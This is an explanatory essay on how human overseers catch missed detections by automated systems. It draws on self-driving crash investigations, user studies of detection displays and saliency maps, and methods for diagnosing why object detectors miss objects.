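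Uber rarely reviewed the video from inside its cars, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew in each car from two people to one, so the driver had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road. After the crash, it brought back the second person and installed a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

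A camera like this can check whether operators are looking at the road, but not whether they have recognised a hazard or realised that the car will not respond to it. We can learn little about that kind of failure from the Tempe crash, because the operator wasn't watching the road.

### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Drivers of assisted cars are in a similar position to Uber's operator, but without the three weeks of training. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

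The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. FSD relies only on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can blind. Its software is meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

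NHTSA does not state whether the software had detected the pedestrian in the fatal crash. The crashes involving vehicles ahead are clearer examples of misses. These misses are also hard for a driver to catch, because the driver is looking through the same glare or dust as the cameras. At 110 km/h, a driver alerted one second before a crash has 31 metres left, but needs 98 metres to stop with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

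Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility, and estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the American site Electrek, describes 24 requests for information that the regulator sent to Tesla in July. One concerns a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, which would make it easier to overlook.

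The analysis was still open in October 2026, when a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they have not confirmed that the system was active (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026), so the crash is weak evidence about what FSD detects.

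### Braking for nothing

The same regulator also investigated Tesla's false alarms. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) describes drivers' complaints that their cars slowed by 16 to 32 km/h at highway speed with nothing ahead. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents, none of which was a crash. The regulator closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 after concluding that the braking posed little risk of rear-end collisions. It also concluded that Tesla's software updates had worked, because reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026 (Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) relays these figures from Reuters).

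Thousands of false alarms caused no recorded crash, while a handful of failures to detect or warn killed one person and injured another. This fits the earlier argument that a miss usually costs far more than a false alarm. But the two sets of numbers are not comparable. A driver feels every false braking event and can report it, but a driver who brakes for a car the system has missed may never know about the miss, because as far as the driver can tell, the system might have been about to brake. Misses therefore tend to be recorded only when someone crashes. Even the crash counts may be too low, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

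The problems in the two inquiries may share a cause. Complaints about phantom braking increased after Tesla stopped using radar alongside its cameras in 2021, and the regulator is also examining how the camera-only system performs in poor visibility. A weaker set of sensors can increase both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the detection threshold reduces one but increases the other. Removing radar may not explain the increase in complaints, though, because they also increased after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking.

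### Showing drivers what the car has detected

If drivers could see what the car had detected, they could notice a miss before the car failed to brake. The tablet in Uber's test car showed the route and the car's movement, but not the objects around the car. Some newer cars have displays that explain what the system is doing, and researchers have tested how these displays affect the people watching them.

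In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), 216 people watched a video of a drive through a busy German city and imagined they were in an automated car. Most groups saw coloured overlays, as if on the windscreen, showing the road users and signs a neural network had detected, predictions of what the road users would do next, the car's planned path, or some combination of these. One group saw none. People rated the predictions worst, and when they disliked a display they also thought less of the car's abilities. Colley and colleagues concluded that the results suggested people trust automated vehicles too much overall.

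The researchers coloured every relevant road user, not only the dangerous ones, because they assumed passengers would think the car had not detected an uncoloured object. An overseer needs to make this inference to catch a miss, but the experiment didn't test whether passengers make it. It measured mental workload, trust, perceived safety, preference, how well people thought they understood the situation, and their opinion of the car's abilities. None of these measures would show whether anyone had noticed an uncoloured cyclist.

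Earlier experiments that Colley and colleagues review found that colouring the detected objects improved people's ratings of their own situation awareness (their grasp of what is around them and what is about to happen) but did not increase their trust. A higher rating doesn't guarantee that people notice more, and a display that looks complete could make them feel better informed even when it leaves out the object that matters.

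Other displays show how uncertain the system is instead of what it has detected. In one experiment by Helldin and colleagues, bars showed how well the system could cope at that moment, and drivers took over faster and trusted the system less. The lower trust was probably appropriate when the system was close to its limits. However, Colley and colleagues point out that abstract signals like this don't let people identify the cause of the uncertainty. A driver who sees a low bar knows to be careful but still has to find any cyclist the system has missed.

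In *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), 39 people rode in a virtual-reality simulator while the car explained its actions aloud. Some explanations were specific enough to expose detection errors, such as calling a van a bus, and others were too vague to reveal them. Passengers became more anxious when the specific explanations exposed errors. But the vague explanations, which hid every error, did not make people feel safer than specific ones that exposed only a few. All the errors were wrong labels for objects the car had detected, so the experiment did not test how people react to missed objects.

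In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people videos of simulated drives in which the car explained what it was doing and why. Each person saw every drive three times, once with a correct explanation, once with a wrong reason, and once with both a wrong description and a wrong reason. Although the driving was identical in all three versions and always lawful, wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, less confident in its driving and more inclined to take control. More serious errors had larger effects.

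People therefore lower their trust when they can see an error, even one that makes no difference to the driving. This could help with misses if drivers noticed them. But a visible, harmless error, such as a van labelled as a bus, may lower trust more than a missed cyclist that nobody spots, so people could keep trusting a system that makes dangerous mistakes.

In de Witte and colleagues' aquarium experiment, missing boxes did lower trust, but those were obvious gaps in still photographs. A driver has to compare the display with a moving road. With a dashboard screen, the car travels 14 metres at 50 km/h during each one-second look down, and the driver has to remember which road users were there to find the one missing from the screen. Boxes drawn on the windscreen would remove the need to remember, since a cyclist without a box would appear among road users that have one. This advantage is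 plausible, but these three experiments don't show that drivers would notice the missing box in time.

### When nobody is behind the wheel

In a driverless car, no driver or safety operator is watching the road to catch a miss, and remote assistants handle only what the software refers to them. This arrangement failed in a documented Waymo school bus case in January 2026, but the failure was not a miss, because the software had registered the bus and needed help only with the bus's signals.

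A remote assistant could probably do little about a failure like the one in Tempe. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's system predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path, so it would have had no obvious reason to request help. It recognised the emergency at 1.2 seconds. If it had requested help then, sending the scene and receiving an answer would have taken 0.3 seconds at Waymo's typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds, leaving 0.9 seconds for a person to understand the situation and respond.

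Software could request help earlier, whenever it is unsure. In Tempe, the classification kept changing from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, and automatic warnings of possible misses try to use signs of trouble like this. But each request takes up an assistant's time. With about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, one minute of help per car per hour would keep 50 of them busy on average, and twice as many requests would need 100. Lowering the threshold for requesting help therefore involves the same trade-off as lowering the threshold for showing a box, and the slower answers would also affect the cars that really need help.

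When the software misses a road user without registering any uncertainty, the miss will usually come to light only afterwards, when engineers review recordings or someone reports a near miss or a crash. Kaufman and colleagues note that Waymo's cars, like Tesla's, have displays that communicate with the people inside, so passengers may notice a miss sooner. But a passenger in the back seat who sees that a cyclist is missing from the screen can't use the brake pedal.

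## Whether users can learn to tell a detector's misses from its hits

A driver or safety operator could brake earlier if they knew which road users their car tends to miss. An operator who knew that Uber's system handled pedestrians badly away from crosswalks could have slowed down for every such pedestrian without waiting to see what the car did. People might learn a detector's weaknesses by watching it succeed and fail, much as a driving instructor learns a student's weak spots. The 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues tested this on a small scale. People learned to predict false alarms but not misses, although the details of the experiment make that contrast less clear.

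### A test before and after 32 examples

The 68 participants were aged 18 to 30 and came from a local university. The researchers drew three sets of 32 images from CODA, a collection of real road scenes that contain unusual objects. Participants studied one set during training and took prediction tests on the other two, one before training and one after. Some participants got the two test sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for learning.

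The researchers also balanced each set so that the detector, YOLOv5s, made about as many errors as hits, with the errors split about evenly between misses and false alarms. It therefore made about two hits for every miss, finding only about two-thirds of the vehicles in these scenes.

The main test was the prediction task described earlier, in which participants clicked on the boxed vehicles they thought the detector would find and on the false alarms they expected. In a second test, counterfactual simulation, they saw a vehicle that the detector had found, then the same vehicle with a patch of coloured noise over about 5% of its box, and judged whether the detector's output would change.

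Between the two rounds of tests, participants studied the 32 training images, with the detector's hits boxed in green, its misses in blue and its false alarms in red. One group saw only the boxes, while the other could also switch to a view with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the regions that most influenced the detector's output.

### Separating ability from optimism

Someone who correctly predicts 90% of a detector's hits may know the detector well, or may simply expect it to find nearly everything. To separate the two, Qi and colleagues used d′, the measure that earlier separated mammogram readers' ability from their caution. Here it compares how often a person expects detection for vehicles the detector finds with how often they expect it for vehicles the detector misses:

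$$d' = z\left(\frac{\text{hits the person expects}}{\text{all hits}}\right) - z\left(\frac{\text{misses the person takes for hits}}{\text{all misses}}\right)$$

With z defined as before, a user who expects the detector to succeed on 70% of its actual hits and 50% of its actual misses has a d′ of z(70%) − z(50%) = 0.52 − 0 = 0.52. Users can have nearly the same d′ but differ greatly in how optimistic they are about the detector.

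| User | Expects detection for real hits | Expects detection for real misses | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 50% | 30% | 0.52 |
| User in the example | 70% | 50% | 0.52 |
| Optimist | 90% | 78% | 0.51 |
| Guesser | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A d′ of 0.52 indicates a weak ability to tell misses from hits. Shown one vehicle that the detector found and one that it missed, such a user would pick out the miss about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This ability would help even less on the road, where misses are rarer. If a detector found 94 of 100 vehicles, the user in the example would expect it to miss 28 of the 94 it found and three of the six it missed. Only three of those 31 vehicles would need the user's attention.

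### What improved and what did not

The table gives the main results for all 68 participants. F measures the average change after training relative to how much the change varied from person to person, and p is the probability of a change at least that large if training had no effect. The square root of F/68 is roughly the size of the average change in standard deviations of people's individual changes.

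| What participants did | F | p | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed more false alarms | 29.35 | below .001 | 0.66 |
| Predicted a larger share of the real false alarms | 14.59 | below .001 | 0.46 |
| Judged better which covered parts would matter | 7.17 | .009 | 0.32 |
| Told misses from hits (d′) | 1.38 | .244 | 0.14 |

The saliency maps made no detectable difference to any of these, which is a common outcome. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared showing a map with showing no explanation. Of those 47, 55% found benefits, 70% found null effects, and some found both. When the task was to predict a model's output, no study found a consistent benefit.

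The result for misses is weaker evidence than the table might suggest. With 68 people, the true change in d′ could plausibly be zero or an improvement of up to about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly as large as the gain in predicting false alarms. If the true change is about 0.14, an experiment would need almost 400 people to have a good chance of detecting it, but Qi and colleagues had planned for medium-sized effects. They tested whether each gain was larger than zero, but not whether the gain on false alarms was larger than the gain on misses. They also report the change in d′ without its average level, so participants may already have been fairly good at spotting likely misses before training and had less left to learn.

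The experiment therefore shows that people learned something about false alarms from 32 images, but any learning about misses was too small to detect with this sample.

### Guessing more is not the same as knowing more

Participants can't raise their miss score, d′, just by expecting more misses, because they would also expect more of the real hits to be misses. But the false alarm score is the share of the detector's false alarms that a participant clicked, with no deduction for clicks on things the detector had ignored, so extra guesses can raise it.

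Suppose a test set contains ten false alarms. Before training, a participant guesses five false alarms by clicking things that aren't vehicles, and two are right. After training, the participant clicks ten and gets four right. The score, which is the share of the ten false alarms found, rises from 20% to 40%, but the share of clicks that were right stays at 40%. The actual participants guessed many more false alarms after training, so some of their improvement probably came from guessing more.

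They also had an easy lesson to learn. Qi and colleagues found signs that participants started out assuming the detector would perform as they did. People rarely see a car where there is none, so anyone who assumes this has little reason to predict false alarms. A few red boxes are enough to correct the assumption. Participants can learn from blue boxes that the detector misses vehicles, but their d′ rises only if they learn which vehicles it misses.

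The eye-tracking data are consistent with some over-guessing. After training, participants' eye movements became less predictable from one image to the next. Participants whose eye movements changed more in this way tended to improve more at predicting false alarms, but their beliefs about the detector's precision also tended to move further from the truth. Both relationships were weak, each accounting for less than 10% of the differences between people.

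Even so, guesswork probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A road scene contains many things that aren't vehicles, so random extra clicks would seldom land on the few that the detector had marked as vehicles. The participants probably learned what kinds of things the detector mistakes for vehicles, but this experiment can't show how well they learned it.

### What people believed about the detector as a whole

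An overseer also needs a sense of how the detector performs in general, for instance whether it does worse in crowded scenes. Qi and colleagues call this system-level understanding and measured it from the same clicks. For each image, they calculated a predicted sensitivity from the vehicles a participant expected the detector to find, and a predicted precision from the false alarms the participant expected. They then compared these predictions with the participant's own performance at finding vehicles and with the detector's actual performance.

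After training, participants seemed to stop assuming that the detector performed as they did. Their predictions of its sensitivity and precision were less like their own performance (p = .011 and p < .001), but no closer to the detector's actual performance (p = .439 and .375).

Qi and colleagues call this an illusory sense of understanding and connect it to a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which people overestimated how well they understood a whole system after seeing explanations of single cases. Psychologists call the general tendency the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how a zip or a toilet works until someone asks them to explain it. An operator who has spent weeks in a test car could easily overestimate how well they understand its detector, having seen thousands of individual detections but never a summary of its errors.

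However, Qi's experiment did not measure the illusion, because nobody asked the participants how well they thought they understood the detector. Their beliefs changed without becoming more accurate, but the evidence of overconfidence comes from Chromik's experiment.

The measure of accuracy is also narrower than its name suggests. The researchers used cosine similarity, which treats a participant's predictions for all the images as one list of numbers, A, and the true values as another, B:

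$$\text{similarity} = \frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

This measures whether the two lists rise and fall together, regardless of their overall level. For example, the detector's real sensitivity might be 100% on one image and 50% on another, an average of 75%.

| Predicted sensitivity on the two images | Average prediction | Similarity to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 0.95 |
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 0.95 |
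| 60% and 30% | 45% | 1.00 |

Someone who lowers both predictions from 90% to 75% has the right average, but their similarity score doesn't change. Someone who is 30 points too pessimistic on average gets a perfect score, because they correctly predict that the detector will do half as well on the second image. Qi's participants may therefore have learned roughly how often the detector misses vehicles, but they did not measurably learn which scenes it struggles with, which an overseer needs to know to decide when to take over.

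### The same question with an image classifier

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with an image classifier, which labels a whole picture instead of drawing boxes. A miss here is a picture of a horse that the classifier doesn't label "horse". The 64 participants, who all had a technical background, judged the same 14 pictures, half for the label "cat" and half for "horse". The classifier had correctly labelled the animal in six, missed it in four and given a false label to the other four.

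For each picture, participants saw 12 similar examples with their outcomes (six hits, three misses and three false alarms) and predicted whether the classifier would recognise the animal. They earned an extra £0.50 for every correct answer. The half who also saw saliency maps for the examples got 60.7% of their predictions right, compared with 55.1% for those without maps (p = .045).

Across both groups, people were right about 79.4% of the hits, 46.9% of the false alarms and only 36.7% of the misses, on which they did worse than random guessing. Much of this pattern came from optimism. Participants predicted that the classifier would be correct 67.3% of the time, but it was correct on 42.9% of the pictures. Anyone who expects a system to succeed will do well on its hits and badly on its misses. Participants could still tell the classifier's misses from its hits slightly better than chance,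 because they predicted success on 79.4% of the hits and 63.3% of the misses. This gives a d′ of z(79.4%) − z(63.3%), or about 0.48, which is about the same weak ability as the user in the earlier example.

Alqaraawi and colleagues give other figures in their conclusion, 43.8% for misses and 49.2% for false alarms. These seem to describe only the participants who saw maps, because they fit that group's overall score of 60.7% if it scored about 80% on hits. If so, the other group's figures can be calculated by subtraction.

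| Correct predictions | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (6 pictures) | 80% | 79% |
| False alarms (4 pictures) | 49% | 45% |
| Misses (4 pictures) | 44% | 30% |

If this is right, most of the benefit of the maps was in predicting misses, and d′ rose from about 0.27 to 0.67. That would be surprising, because the maps for missed examples highlight almost nothing. Participants may have learned from the maps for hits instead. Participants who saw maps were more likely to name particular parts of the horse, such as its legs, as what the classifier responds to. Someone who thinks the classifier needs legs has a reason to expect a miss when the legs are out of view.

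But the figures for misses come from only four pictures, so one unusual picture could change them a lot. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about individual types of outcome, because they did not fully vary the order of the pictures and included no pictures in which the classifier correctly found nothing.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict over the maps. Qi and colleagues suggest that their participants already looked at the parts of a vehicle that the detector uses, so the maps added nothing. To check, they replaced the regions people had looked at most with noise, step by step, and recorded how the detector's confidence changed, then did the same with the regions highlighted in the saliency maps. The two methods had similar effects on the detector and tended to work well on the same images (a correlation of 0.79 in the prediction test).

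### Why misses may be harder to learn

If people look at the right parts of a vehicle and still can't predict the misses, part of the reason may be that a miss often has no visible cause. For example, if a red box in the training images marks a false alarm on a roadside container, the viewer can see that the container looks a bit like a van and can watch for other boxy objects. But when a blue box marks a missed car, often nothing in the picture explains why the detector missed that car and found the one beside it.

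Müller notes in the railway study that people seem to use their own perception as a guide to what an AI can see. For YOLOv5s this is a poor guide. *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios*, from the same laboratory as Qi's experiment, found that the detector matched expert human performance on vehicles, even when they were partly hidden or the image was degraded, but was much worse than people at finding pedestrians. An overseer who expects it to miss a half-hidden van may often be wrong. The same overseer may not expect it to miss a pedestrian in plain view, which is the miss most likely to kill someone. Qi's participants predicted only vehicles, so it is unknown whether they would have learned this weakness.

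People don't always misjudge in this way. Müller also cites experiments in which people could often predict when and how a classifier would mislabel an image. But wrong labels, like false alarms, usually result from a visible resemblance.

A detector's confidence threshold makes its output harder to predict from the image. If a detector shows every box that scores at least 0.25, it marks a car that scores 0.26 and misses one that scores 0.24, even though the two cars may look equally clear. In pilot tests, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that participants could hardly predict the outcome for pictures with scores close to the threshold, so the researchers excluded these pictures from the experiment. False alarms that score just above the threshold are hard to predict for the same reason, so the threshold doesn't explain why misses are harder to predict than false alarms. Lowering the threshold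 removes the highest-scoring misses and so changes which misses an overseer has to predict.

The number of separate causes behind a detector's errors may matter more. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (2026) proposes that people can predict even a complex algorithm if it follows an idea that they already have, can hold in mind as a single thing and can apply in the same way as the algorithm. "It marks trailers as cars" could be such an idea. Under this theory, a simpler model is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate prediction. Misses can come from occlusion, an odd shape, poor light or a duplicate-removal step that deletes a correct box because two cars overlap. Users would need a separate rule for each cause, and 32 images contain few examples of any one.

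Müller's review describes a similar limit with classifiers. Saliency maps helped people learn how a model told apart two similar types of leaf, but not when a model would confuse two similar species of fox. The leaf task had a strategy to discover, but the fox errors may have followed no pattern, or at least none that people could see.

People may also not try very hard to work out the pattern. In Müller's first railway experiment, participants explained each of their ratings in writing, and 63% of the explanations mentioned that the AI had missed someone. Each type of remark about the AI's capabilities, such as that it had found smaller people in other images, appeared in under 2% of explanations. Participants had to rate the AI, not predict what it would do, so they had little need to generalise. An overseer watching the road has less time to generalise than they did.

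### Telling people where a detector fails

If users struggle to see the pattern in examples, someone could describe it to them in words. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tried this after an earlier study by the same group. In that earlier study, participants had to work out for themselves where an AI was weak. Only half described the weak areas correctly, and those who did performed significantly better.

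In the new experiment, participants said whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light, with the help of a Faster R-CNN detector. The preparation took several steps:

1. Twenty-five people did the task with and without the detector.
2. An algorithm searched for groups of similar images on which people relied on the detector too much or too little.
3. A language model described each group in words, for example as a clear and uncongested highway at night.
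4. New participants went through a lesson on each of ten groups. They judged one image, learned whether they and the detector had been right, and then read the description and advice on whether to use the detector's answer. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

About 50 people took part in each condition, and each judged 20 images. Participants who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who used the detector without lessons. The difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .042). People working alone scored 78.5% and the detector alone scored 79.0%, so people who used the detector without lessons did no better than either. Another group got examples and feedback without the written descriptions, using image groups that a different algorithm had found. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better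 than the group without lessons. The written descriptions may have helped, but the difference between the two kinds of lesson could be due to chance.

The lessons may have taught people something about misses, but Mozannar and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, so the gain could have come from catching misses, dismissing false alarms or both. Every participant, with or without lessons, first saw a card that gave the detector's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights, 90% on images with more than five and 86% on images with none. The question was whether the image contained a light, so the detector missed the lights in 38% of images with one to four and raised a false alarm on 14% of images with none. The card would be hard to use against misses, because a person who can't see any lights doesn't know whether the image has three or none. A description such as "highway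 at night" is more useful, since the overseer can recognise the scene without having found a light.

Making explanations interactive seems to improve understanding less. In Hogue's *From Transparency to Agency* (2026), 150 participants used either a basic detector for camouflaged objects, which people also struggle to see, or one with interactive explanations. They then took standardised assessments of their understanding and trust. The interactive system made people feel more engaged but did not significantly improve their understanding, and it increased trust only modestly. Participants already understood the system's capabilities well, which left little room for improvement. Predicting which camouflaged object a system will miss is also harder than understanding its capabilities, so the study doesn't show whether interaction would help people predict misses.

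### From 68 students to an overseer

Nobody appears to have repeated Qi's experiment since 2024, so the finding about misses comes from one group of students in one session. YOLOv5s is a small model from 2020, built for speed. Newer detectors make fewer errors, and their misses may follow different patterns. The scenes were deliberately unusual, and people might more easily learn how a detector fails on ordinary roads, where the same situations recur.

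The experiment included no medical images, and Qi and colleagues mention a missed tumour only as an example of a miss with severe consequences. Radiologists might do better than the students. The commercial breast cancer software described earlier missed more tumours in dense tissue, and a radiologist can see that a breast is dense before finding anything in it. Like the description of a highway at night, this pattern would help the radiologist decide which scans to search more carefully, although not where on the scan to look. Radiologists also know far more about tumours than the students knew about object detectors. However, they rarely find out quickly that the detector has missed a tumour.

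It is also uncertain how much predicting errors helps an overseer. Müller's review cites a warning that results from proxy tasks like Qi's can differ from those of the decisions people actually have to make. A driver who could pick out the detector's likely misses in a still photograph might not have time to do so at 50 km/h.

In one respect, the students had a much easier task than an overseer would. The detector missed about a third of the vehicles in their training images, and a blue box marked every miss. With a detector that misses 6% of vehicles, a person would have to study about 180 similar images to see as many misses, and someone would have to mark them.

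## Why saliency maps say little about missed objects

The saliency maps in Qi's experiment made no detectable difference to what people learned, which is hardly surprising for misses. A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a number the detector has produced, usually the confidence score of a box. A false alarm comes with a box and a score, so a map can show which part of a roadside container made the detector report a van. A miss leaves no box on the screen, so there is no score to explain. Qi and colleagues point out that current methods typically highlight nothing on objects the detector did not find. Participants who switched to the heat map for a vehicle marked in blue as a miss would probably have seen little there.

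Engineers can get around this by choosing for themselves which box to explain, though how easily depends on how the method makes its maps.

### Covering the image at random

Petsiuk and colleagues designed D-RISE to work without any access to the inside of the detector. It needs only the images that go in and the boxes that come out. Someone first chooses a target, which is a box with a class label. The program then takes three steps:

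1. It makes thousands of copies of the image (5,000 in most of the published examples) and covers a random half of each.
2. It runs the detector on every copy and finds the candidate box that is most similar to the target.
3. It adds up all the masks, giving more weight to those that left a similar box in place.

The similarity between the target t and a candidate j has three factors:

$$s(t,j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \times \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|} \times O_j$$

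L is the position of the box, P its list of class probabilities and O its objectness score. Because the factors multiply, a candidate has to match the target on all of them to score well. For detectors that have no objectness score, D-RISE leaves out the last factor. The weight of mask i is the similarity of the best candidate, and the saliency map H is the weighted sum of the masks:

$$w_i = \max_j s(t,j) \qquad H = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

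Here M_i is 1 where the mask leaves the image visible and 0 where it covers it.

If the target is a box around a car, one masked copy of the image might produce two candidate boxes near it. The first has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, for a product of 0.50. The second has 0.3, 0.95 and 0.9, for a product of 0.26. The mask's weight is the larger product, 0.50. The rest of the example divides the image into four regions and uses the six masks that leave two of them visible.

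| Visible regions | Weight |
|---|---|
| Front and rear of the car | 0.80 |
| Front and road | 0.50 |
| Front and sky | 0.50 |
| Rear and road | 0.20 |
| Rear and sky | 0.20 |
| Road and sky | 0.00 |

The front of the car is visible in three masks, with an average weight of 0.60. The rear averages 0.40, and the road and the sky 0.23 each. The map is brightest at the front of the car, the part this detector depends on most. The road and the sky contribute nothing to the detection, but they get some weight because they were sometimes visible together with part of the car. With random masks, this background weight varies from place to place, which is one source of the noisy backgrounds that critics of D-RISE complain about. The method is also slow. On their hardware, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN.

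### Tracing a score back through the network

Gradient methods are much faster, but they need access to the network itself. A late layer of the network holds many grids of numbers, called channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The gradient of a box's score with respect to one of these numbers is the amount the score would change if that number rose slightly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection*, multiply each number by its gradient and add up the results across channels. For the score y of box m and the channels A^k, their FullGrad-CAM map is

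$$S_m = \mu\left(\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial y_m}{\partial A^k} \circ A^k\right)\right)$$

The symbol ∘ means multiplying position by position, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and μ rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. The older Grad-CAM averages each gradient over the whole image, which discards information about position, so its maps for one car tend to highlight the other cars too.

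Qi's participants saw maps from a variant, FullGrad-CAM++, which also sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

$$S_m = \mu\left(\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial A^k}\right) \circ A^k\right)\right)$$

Suppose that at one position two channels have values of 2 and 3, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2. FullGrad-CAM gives 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. FullGrad-CAM++ drops the second channel because that channel lowers the detector's score, so it gives 1.0. Dropping it is reasonable for explaining why the detector reported a car. But an engineer investigating a missed car would most like to see the evidence that lowered the score, which FullGrad-CAM++ removes.

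### Using the missed object as the target

D-RISE can use a target box that the detector didn't produce. For a backpack that a detector missed, Petsiuk and colleagues used the true box as the target, with the class set to "backpack" and the objectness to 1, and the map highlighted the backpack's straps. They suggest that a map like this means the detector has learned useful features and probably lost the object at a later step, such as duplicate removal. A blank map would suggest that it never learned the features.

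Both readings can be wrong. A candidate that scored slightly below the threshold would also produce a highlighted map, because the similarity formula doesn't include the threshold. The class factor also ignores how confident the detector is overall. A candidate with probabilities of 0.20 for "car" and 0.05 for "truck" has a class similarity of 0.97 to a target that is certainly a car. If the detector has no objectness score, nothing else in the formula reflects the low confidence.

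A blank map is also ambiguous. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested several explanation methods on a classifier that looks for AI-generated images. One method returned a blank map for all 100 frames because of how the software computed gradients. Maps from RISE, the method for image classifiers that D-RISE extends, contained no positive evidence on 96 of the 100 frames, the same 96 that the classifier had missed. Those blank maps reflected the misses but didn't explain them.

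Petsiuk and colleagues argue that gradient methods can't explain a missed object, because there is no score to start from. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022), in *DExT*, partly avoid this problem by using the output box closest to the true one, even if the detector never displayed it. In one image, the detector EfficientDet-D0 missed a motorcycle because the closest box scored 0.13, below the 0.5 threshold. The map highlighted the motorcycle's tank and throttle, so the detector had responded to the right object, but too weakly. In another image, it missed a couch that scored 0.31, and the map highlighted the couch and a cat lying on it. Padmanabhan and colleagues think the cat probably hid too much of the couch. This is plausible, but the map can't confirm it. They would need to know how the couch scores without the cat.

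An engineer with labelled images can use these maps to look for patterns, such as whether the detector relies on visible straps to recognise a backpack. But the analysis is only as complete as the labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-examined samples from four standard datasets and found objects that the original annotators had missed. If the annotator and the detector both overlook a pedestrian, that pedestrian never enters the analysis, and people who are hard to see are probably overrepresented among those left out.

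An overseer can't use these maps to find a miss, because they must already have found the missed object to draw a box around it. In principle, they could ask for an explanation of every unmarked patch, but that would mean searching the whole image again. A driver also wouldn't have time for D-RISE, since a car at 50 km/h travels almost a kilometre in the 70 seconds it takes to produce a map.

Radiologists might be a partial exception. Some of Alberdi's readers may have noticed a doubtful area and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. A radiologist in that position could draw a box around the area and request a saliency map showing what the detector responded to there. But a blank map might only make the radiologist more confident in dismissing a tumour.

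### Where the detector loses the object

Engineers can often learn more by checking what happened to the candidate boxes than by drawing a heat map. Miller and colleagues wrote a procedure that finds the step at which a detector lost an object. For each miss, it checks the following in order:

1. Did any adjusted box overlap the object by at least 0.5 and score at least 0.3 for the right class? If so, the detector had a correct box and duplicate removal deleted it.
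2. Did any adjusted box overlap the object well enough, but with too low a score for the right class? If so, the classifier took the object for background or for something else.
3. Did a candidate overlap the object before the detector adjusted its edges? If so, the adjustment moved the box away.
4. If none of these is true, the detector never had a suitable candidate.

They applied it to two detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where the detectors missed about 30% of the objects. The table gives the share of those misses at each step.

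| Where the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable candidate | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Score too low for the right class | 70.4% | 87.4% |
| Deleted as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| Box badly placed | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Low scores were the main cause of misses in both detectors. Faster R-CNN missed more objects for lack of a candidate, probably because it discards most regions early and RetinaNet doesn't.

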